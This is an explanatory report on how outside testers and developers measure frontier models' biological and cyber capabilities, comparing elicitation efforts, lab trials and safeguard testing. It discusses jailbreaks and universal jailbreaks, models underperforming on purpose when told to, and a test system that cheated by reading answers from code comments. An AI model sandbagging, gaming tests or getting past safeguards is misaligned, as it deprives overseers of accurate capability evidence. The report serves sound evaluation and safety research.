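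Test results also depend on whether the model gets feedback while it works. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not. An outside test that gives this feedback is a reasonable simulation of a hacker with a target to practise on, but a poor one of someone seeking advice about biology.

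### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, worked best of the methods tested in *The Elicitation Game*, but it can also teach the model something new. If a team trains a model on hundreds of solved hacking problems, its test may measure skills the model learned from that training rather than ones it already had. The result is still relevant to an open-weight model, which attackers can also train, but less relevant to a model that people can reach only through an app.

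Refusals can also hide abilities, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses. Even such a "helpful-only" model may keep some reluctance, according to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. Redwood expects the reluctance to go away if the training includes some dangerous tasks.

Outsiders with ordinary accounts usually have to get past the model's refusals, and doing so can make its answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite experiments in which jailbreaks cut accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. The developer therefore starts with an advantage. If an outsider still gets a higher score on the same test, that is fairly strong evidence that the developer's testing fell short in some other way, such as giving the model too few attempts or tools.

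### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that one tester could not get the model to do it. Riegler and colleagues therefore describe a developer's capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a better idea may get it to do more.

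Small shortfalls in elicitation can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that a tester who gets 95% of the possible performance on each of nine aspects of elicitation gets only 63% overall. They note that this treats the nine as independent, when in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

A test can also have too few hard tasks to measure the limit of a model's ability. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in one of its cyber suites, even with only 2.5 million tokens each. The suite could therefore establish only a minimum for their capability.

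A test result sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are real. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' system seemed to find every flaw because its software was reading the answers from comments in the program. METR uses automated scans to look for cheating and has several people review suspicious runs. An outside tester who finds a surprisingly high score needs similar checks before announcing that the developer missed something.

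Developers need an upper bound on a model's capabilities to say that it has not reached a threshold, because they are claiming that the people they worry about can't get more out of it than the tests did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that lower bounds are useful for setting security measures but leave developers unsure how much further to go. Riegler and colleagues, citing Redwood's analysis, accept that elicitation can give an upper bound only under strong assumptions.

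According to Redwood Research, a developer would have to show that its testers are at least as capable as the human attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try. The same team could not stand in for everyone who works on open AI software, so the developer must repeat the tests as published methods improve. Repeating the tests works only while the developer controls the model and can respond to a bad result. Once people have downloaded the weights, a later test can still reveal a problem, but the developer can't recall the model.

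The developer also has to rule out the possibility that the model is underperforming on purpose. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing it unprompted.

Test scores can also support an upper bound on a model's capability. If they stop rising as the token budget grows, testers have less reason to think a larger budget would change the result. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which scores level off. But a plateau found with one scaffold may not hold for another, which might make better use of the extra tokens.

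Outside testers may need the developer's help to establish more than a lower bound on a model's capabilities. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on assurances about what OpenAI knew about the model, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that METR had received any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. A tester with an ordinary account has no such assurances.

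### When is a gap in effort excusable?

An outsider's higher score doesn't prove that the developer was careless, because a developer can't try everything before release. Whether it was careless depends largely on what it could have known at the time. According to AISI, extra tokens rarely changed cyber results until about November 2025, so a developer could reasonably defend a limit of 2 million tokens in summer 2025. After AISI published its findings in March 2026, that limit was much harder to defend, at least if the developer made a cyber determination without checking any larger budget. The findings were a weaker warning for software engineering, because AISI itself noted METR's evidence that the gains might not carry over.

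Irregular suggests measuring the cost to an attacker by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 an attempt, a 2% success rate means $500 per success. Many criminals could afford that, so a developer could not dismiss fifty attempts as unrealistic because of the cost.

Some methods are far more expensive. Riegler and colleagues describe an automated search for better scaffolds that used 192 graphics processors for seven days and led to the discovery of ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. A government or a rich criminal group could pay for that, but a lone novice couldn't, so a developer whose threshold concerns novices has a fair reason not to have tried the same search. That reason becomes weaker as token prices fall, and also once someone publishes the finished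 scaffold, because a novice can then use it without paying for the search.

Developers also can't test with tools that don't exist yet. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn out models' hidden capabilities, sometimes long after release, so a developer should expect this even if it can't predict how it will happen. It can leave a margin between its score and the threshold, publish the budget and scaffold behind the score, and test again when better methods appear. A developer may be excused for its original score if a better scaffold appeared only after release, but not for still relying on that score a year later without having tried the scaffold.

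## Have outsiders found dangerous capabilities that developers had ruled out or played down?

Outsiders have several times elicited stronger capabilities from a model than its developer did, but the leading cases do not show that a model had reached a threshold its developer had ruled out. In biology, critics have mostly measured something other than what the threshold describes. In cybersecurity, they have often used software that the developer had not tried, so their results are better evidence that the developer's testing was weak than that its conclusion was wrong. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped ruling out some dangerous capabilities, so outsiders have fewer claims to contradict.

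### Could models from 2024 already help with biological weapons?

In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all said that their models added little to the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o as low risk in every category except persuasion, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). To test the model's biological abilities, OpenAI had randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse.

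Meta tested Llama 3 by giving teams of two six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) it judged that releasing the model carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

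Anthropic expressed its view through the safeguards it applied. In October 2024, its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* placed all the company's models under its ordinary safeguards, known as ASL-2. A model that reached its weapons threshold would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Later that month Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the US and UK government institutes had jointly tested before release, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from NIST, the US standards agency.

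Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report for the research institute RAND, disagreed with such assessments. In dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found that all three accurately guided them through a laboratory procedure for producing a live virus. They concluded that the models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In a June 2025 preprint, they had explicitly challenged recent claims that current models posed minimal risk.

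Much of Brent and McKelvey's case concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. They argue that much of it can be broken into parts that a model can describe, whereas many sceptics think a novice with perfect instructions would still fail without it. Brent and McKelvey's main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who taught himself to make explosives before his 2011 attack despite having no scientific training. He relied heavily on online sources and repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the RAND report.

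The example supports their point that a lack of training may not stop a determined person, but it fits less well with their claim about AI, because Breivik managed without a chatbot. The claim depends on how much more a person like him could do with a model, and a dialogue cannot measure that because it has no comparison group. OpenAI and Meta had both compared their models with the internet, and outside opinion at the time mostly agreed with them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that access to information through public models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access, and cited a US national security commission that had reached the same view.

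The RAND report does not contradict the developers' main finding, since a model can give accurate instructions without giving much uplift. It makes a stronger case against their tests, because a plan written in six hours is weak evidence of what someone could do with months of access to a model, and neither Meta nor OpenAI tested anyone in a laboratory. The developers showed that their models made little difference in short exercises on paper, which does not establish that they would make little difference to an attacker.

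Developers have replied to this kind of evidence in general terms. After other experts warned about biology answers in 2026, Alex Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act, Wilkins reports in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. That is a reasonable objection to relying on dialogues, but Brent and McKelvey had judged the guidance accurate as well as plausible.

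### When a model scores higher than virologists

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with other researchers to measure how well a model can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. The questions often include images, and the question writers tried to choose problems that people could not solve by searching the web. For comparison, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

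SecureBio tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and the model scored almost twice as high as the experts. The results of OpenAI's own tests were more mixed. The table combines results from both, as OpenAI reported them in its GPT-5 system card.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 41% | 22–23% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 54% | 31% |
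| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 48% | 32% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | OpenAI | Below 42% | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI | 63–80% | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |

GPT-5 looks far better than a virologist in the first row but worse than a typical scientist in the fourth, so critics and developers could each cite only the row that suits them. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about weapons risk than two other common benchmarks. One of these inserts artificial errors into public protocols, but in practice someone could look up the correct protocol. The fourth row comes from a harder version of that benchmark.

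Beating experts on the virology test doesn't show that a model can turn a novice into an expert. A model that scores 41% gets most of the questions wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell which answers to trust. A novice also has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice, whereas the test questions already describe the problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but it tested them on computer-based tasks.

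The test matters more as evidence against ruling the capability out. OpenAI's example of a worrying model is one that gives advice comparable to an expert's and good enough for successful troubleshooting. The model in this test beat experts on questions about troubleshooting. A developer could still argue that a lack of practical skills would hold a novice back, but it would need evidence.

### What changed when developers stopped ruling it out?

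In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had determined only that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", not that the model had reached the weapons threshold. That August, OpenAI similarly wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High anyway, mainly to prepare for more capable updates.

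Ho and Berg examined eight developers' biological evaluations to see whether this caution was justified. They found that most of the public benchmarks had become too easy to be useful, and that developers described their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge. For instance, Anthropic set one warning level at five times the score people achieved with the internet alone. That score was 25%, so the warning level would be 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether anyone could score more than 100%. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely right to activate the safeguards because it could not exclude the possibility.

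This does not prove that Brent and McKelvey were right about the models of 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic still maintained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the Sonnet in the RAND dialogues, had been "sufficiently far below" the threshold. But within one generation of models, the company could no longer rule the capability out, so its earlier confidence did not last long, even if it was justified.

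In 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological content filters off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests and got about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's scientists found that it gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement. Two years earlier, such results would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "low" rating for GPT-4o. By 2026 OpenAI had already treated the weaker GPT-5 as High, so the results supported its caution.

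After the limited release, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. This was the more awkward finding for OpenAI, because once a developer concedes that a model may be dangerous, its case for releasing the model depends on how well the safeguards work.

Some developers said much less about their models' capabilities. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Yet when SecureBio tested xAI's Grok 4 that summer, the model scored 45.8% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5. Outsiders can't contradict a determination that a developer never published, so the companies that publish the most also give critics the most claims to check.

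### Did GPT-5 have "hidden hacking power"?

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that the series "does not meet the threshold for high cyber risk" and that the main model was about as good at hacking as the older o3. OpenAI had tested the model on more than 100 public hacking puzzles and five simulated networks, with 30 attempts at each network. GPT-5 did not complete any of the five networks without hints.

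Pattern Labs, an outside security company working with OpenAI, also tested GPT-5. The model performed better than o3, solving 17 of 18 easy challenges and 8 of 14 medium ones, but none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

One result in the system card suggested that GPT-5 might be capable of more. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini completed one of the five networks twice without hints. OpenAI thought the larger model had probably done worse because it tended to produce shorter runs. If so, a set-up that kept GPT-5 working for longer might have raised its score.

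About a week after GPT-5's release, the security firm XBOW announced much better results. XBOW sells an AI agent that looks for flaws in customers' systems, so it had a commercial interest in showing that its agent brings out abilities that other tests miss. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) explains that the firm kept its agent the same and replaced the previous models, a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, with GPT-5.

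With GPT-5, the pass rate of XBOW's agent on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On live systems listed with HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to look for flaws, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. A single run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the old set-up had found, whereas a single run of the old set-up found only 23% of those that GPT-5 had found. Outsiders can't easily check the benchmark, and de Moor and Ziegler acknowledge that XBOW's software wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's supposed attacks on one type of web flaw. Still, a few false alarms would not easily explain such a large difference on live systems.

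The cause of the difference is less clear. XBOW compared GPT-5 with other models inside the same agent but did not report running GPT-5 with and without the agent on the same tasks. Its figures therefore measure how much better GPT-5 was than the earlier models, not how much the agent added. They still conflict with OpenAI's impression that GPT-5 was no great advance. According to de Moor and Ziegler, o3 had been of little use in XBOW's agent, while GPT-5 was the best model the firm had tried.

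De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment, but they could have made a stronger challenge. OpenAI's High threshold includes automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and Pattern Labs had concluded that GPT-5 did not enable this. XBOW's agent was finding and exploiting flaws in real companies' systems, which on a plain reading looks like the capability OpenAI said was missing.

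A good reply is that XBOW's agent had already been breaking into some live websites with older models. If that were enough to meet OpenAI's threshold, Sonnet and Gemini had also met it when combined with XBOW's software, yet few people would have called them a severe risk for that reason. XBOW's security experts had also built much of their own knowledge into the agent's tools and the program that directs it, so OpenAI could fairly say that an ordinary attacker had no such system.

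The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's tests missed much of what GPT-5 could do, but weak evidence that its determination was wrong. The system card repeated OpenAI's warning that such scores are lower bounds. But OpenAI's framework also commits it to using the best tools, and XBOW had shown its agent at a security conference before trying GPT-5. Even if OpenAI could not have copied a commercial product, it could have asked XBOW to run the test.

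OpenAI's later models soon made the argument less important. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The following month, XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was a "step change" in finding flaws, again when run inside XBOW's own agent. This time OpenAI had given the firm early access to the model.

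### Network attacks that models could not manage alone

Academic researchers have found an even bigger effect from added software. *Incalmo* (2025) describes tests on 40 simulated networks where an attacker has to break into one computer and use it to reach others. Leading models using the best existing methods largely failed. The researchers then built a system in which the model plans the general course of the attack and specialised software agents carry out the details. This system reached the most valuable targets in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

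The system also worked in most of the networks with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, and the researchers found that their software mattered more than the size of the model. The results are therefore weak evidence that developers had overlooked an ability in their best models. If a small model does nearly as well, much of the skill is probably in the software. Testers could measure the model's contribution by comparing its results with those of the same software following a fixed plan.

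For XBOW, by contrast, changing the model nearly doubled the number of targets its agent broke into. This may be because live websites vary more than simulated networks, which leaves more for the model to work out.

*Incalmo* makes some later claims less reassuring, though it does not contradict any particular determination by a developer, because the researchers used their own networks and no developer had claimed that its model would fail with this kind of help. A first version appeared in January 2025, seven months before OpenAI reported that GPT-5 could not complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks unaided. Anyone relying on that result therefore had reason to ask how GPT-5 would do with similar software.

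### A case where outside testing agreed with the developer

By September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had itself determined that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or, given only a general goal, "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

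An outside test initially found weaker capabilities than OpenAI had. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra three groups of individual challenges. The model had a perfect average score in two groups and scored about 52% in the third, which tested how well it avoided detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both ways of reaching Critical involve hardened targets, so this seemed to count against OpenAI's rating, though a failed test doesn't establish the limit of what a model can do.

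AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find.

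According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, typically taking about 43 hours and costing $429. The samples are small, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

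AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. This confirmation is useful even though OpenAI had already reported the danger, because developers can gain from exaggerating a model's capabilities as well as from playing them down, since some customers will be impressed by a model that can break into a hardened network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also fit OpenAI's rating of High rather than Critical, though AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

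The test had an important flaw. AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no passwords, but they began much as an attacker would after getting a foothold in the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. OpenAI's threshold refers to an end-to-end attack, but the models may have skipped part of the first stage. AISI plans a separate test of breaking in from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks. It had no security staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether either model could avoid being caught.

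OpenAI did not dispute the finding. According to Thesis9, it told the *Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the company had since launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its result is evidence of the models' capabilities but doesn't measure how well those safeguards work.

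## Have outside tests found less danger than developers claimed?

Some outside tests have found less danger than many experts expected, and critics have used them to argue that AI companies exaggerate. In a large laboratory trial, AI models gave novices no significant advantage. In another test, small, cheap models spotted software flaws that Anthropic had presented as a restricted model's achievements. Both results count against strong claims about AI, but the developers mostly made more cautious claims in their formal determinations.

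### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, whereas earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and, without safety classifiers, the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to the baseline in OpenAI's framework.

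Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. They had a goal, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, and had to find a method, work out the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did, compared with five without it. The table gives the success rates from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

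| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The strongest result was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rate on this task was 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the significance result implies, because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable.

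The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial, and its members might welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and funders had no authority over the design.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This means that if 6.6% of novices would succeed without AI, the results are compatible with AI cutting that to about 1.6%, raising it to about 17%, or anything in between.

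The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Those forecasts came from a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction), which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

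With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. They did the combined analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and the trial is much better evidence against a fivefold increase than against a doubling.

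OpenAI's threshold puts no figure on "meaningful" help, so a doubling might be enough to reach it even if most novices still failed.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found another cause for the novices' failure (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The result had seemed to support the view that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge.

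They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 before doing any assembly. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, but many had also requested others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well with the right pieces. Still, many participants failed at a step they could have completed on a computer, and the models had often given them incorrect advice.

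Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. But newer models still seem to struggle with whole experiments. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning this kind of DNA work, GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol and left 14 of the 50 unsolved after ten attempts. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned but contained errors that only someone who knew the subject would notice.

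The trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer models. Most of these findings described mistakes that newer models no longer make. Queen and Zou did not retest the laboratory trial, but its result is also partly a finding about models' mistakes.

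Repeating the trial would take time. It cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to a METR essay (2026) by a co-author of the trial. Developers released four leading models while it was running. The essay proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between.

### Why do written, computer and laboratory studies disagree?

Studies of biological uplift have found effects ranging from none measurable to large. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this evidence and warn against comparing the estimates directly, because the studies measured different things. The table shows the range of results and adds Anthropic's own trials, as Zhang and colleagues describe them.

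| Study | What people did | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Answered questions about creating a biological threat | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| RAND exercise | Wrote attack plans | No significant difference in viability |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 | Worked on acquiring biological weapons | Notable uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
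| Hong and colleagues | Did laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

Novices using AI improved enough on computer tasks to outscore experts on some tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists scored 22%. Some of the 57 participants spent up to 13 hours on a single problem.

In these tasks the answer is the finished product, so a novice can copy it from the model without understanding it. The best models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, and novices tended to do better when they deferred to the model more. Much of the uplift measured on such tests is the model's own ability.

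One computer-based test found no uplift. In a long virology design task, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of using a model to find information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result is not very reliable.

In laboratory work, a good answer is less likely to lead to success, because a novice has to carry out every step well enough for the next one to work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. More practice with the models might have helped them, although the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells.

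Written plans avoid the practical difficulties, but someone has to judge whether a plan would work without trying it. OpenAI also tested an older model, GPT-4, while Anthropic's trials used models from 2025, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the type of task and how much from better models.

### Could small models do what Claude Mythos Preview did?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers. According to its *Frontier Red Team* post, the aim was to let defenders secure important systems before similar models became widely available.

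Within two days, the security company AISLE argued that much of this ability was already available. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company showed eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, code containing flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The models had much more trouble with a subtler flaw that had been in another operating system for 27 years. One explained it fully, but another called the code "robust".

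AISLE had a commercial interest in this conclusion. It runs its own system for finding and fixing flaws, built to work with many models, and Fort argues that the system matters more than the model. He also published the full transcripts and listed the test's weaknesses.

The main weakness is that AISLE gave each model the faulty section of code, often with a hint, whereas Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found the flaws autonomously. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

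A reader then found that the smallest model still reported a flaw in FreeBSD after the code had been fixed. AISLE repeated the check with more models and added the results to its post. Only one model was right in all three runs, and three models, including the smallest, wrongly reported a flaw every time. A model that labels all code unsafe will detect every real flaw, so the eight successes out of eight were weaker evidence of ability than they had seemed.

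The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a second replication attempt, in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an openly available coding agent. Using an agent is closer to how Anthropic used Mythos Preview, but Vidoc tested leading commercial models, so the attempt could not show what small models can do.

AISLE also did not test the ability that worried Anthropic most. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, this was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. AISLE asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some of their ideas seemed plausible, but nobody tried them.

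The test is good evidence that unrestricted models can also recognise such flaws once someone has found the right code. It does not show that small models could have found the flaws in a whole operating system or attacked that system. It also did not contradict any determination under Anthropic's policy, because the policy has no separate cyber threshold.

### When does finding no effect contradict a developer?

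The laboratory trial is often the strongest evidence for the claim that developers exaggerate biological risk, and it tested some of the models in question. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, was available from the start. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, became available in August.

But both companies had acted as a precaution, and neither had determined that novices would do better with its model. The trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, so its result is consistent with both companies' positions. A study would contradict them only if it showed that any benefit was too small to matter.

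The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to METR. That is a reason to reconsider how strict the safeguards should be, especially if they stop scientists from getting answers to legitimate questions. But the essay recommends building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good classifiers can take months to develop. Anthropic also had to decide on its safeguards in May 2025, before the trial had begun.

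A developer could abuse this argument by dismissing every reassuring study as too small and keeping its safeguards forever. The developer would be more credible if it said in advance what result would persuade it to relax them.

The trial would contradict a stronger claim from a developer, such as that its mid-2025 model would triple a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, because a tripling lies outside the confidence interval. It also undermines the inference that a model which outscores virologists can make a novice work like a virologist. Zhang and colleagues suggested from their computer tests that models may be materially lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. The laboratory results give that suggestion little support for the models of 2025, but it came from outside researchers rather than a developer.

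OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra was also a stronger claim than these precautionary ones, so Irregular's weaker results did count against it. However, AISI's later test outweighed those results.

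## How much effort does it take outsiders to get past safeguards that developers call adequate?

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every AI system whose safeguards it had tested. Developers seldom promise unbreakable safeguards, so the useful measure is how much effort each jailbreak took. Safeguards that anyone can get past in ten minutes protect much less than ones that take a specialist a day.

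### Measuring the strength of a safeguard

The attack success rate, the simplest measure, shows how well one attack works on one set of requests, but not how hard the attack was to find. A tester might reach a rate of 90% after months of research, or just by making the requests directly. The rate also depends on which requests the tester chose and what they counted as an answer.

Some testers instead record how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to the obstacle the first attacker faces. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, others may be able to copy it in a few minutes until the developer blocks it. The hours needed also depend on the expert's skill and luck.

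Testers can also estimate how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. This makes it easy to compare models, or to ask whether a criminal could afford the attack. But the estimate may leave out the expertise and software that the tester already had.

Someone who gets past a chatbot's refusal once may get only one answer, so all three measures can make a single bypass seem to give more access than it does. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, distinguishes a one-off toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, which can support a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model.

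Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 forbidden questions. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker will need about 2,000 attempts on average, which gives the developer many chances to detect the attack through monitoring. With a universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time, the attacker will need only about 22 attempts.

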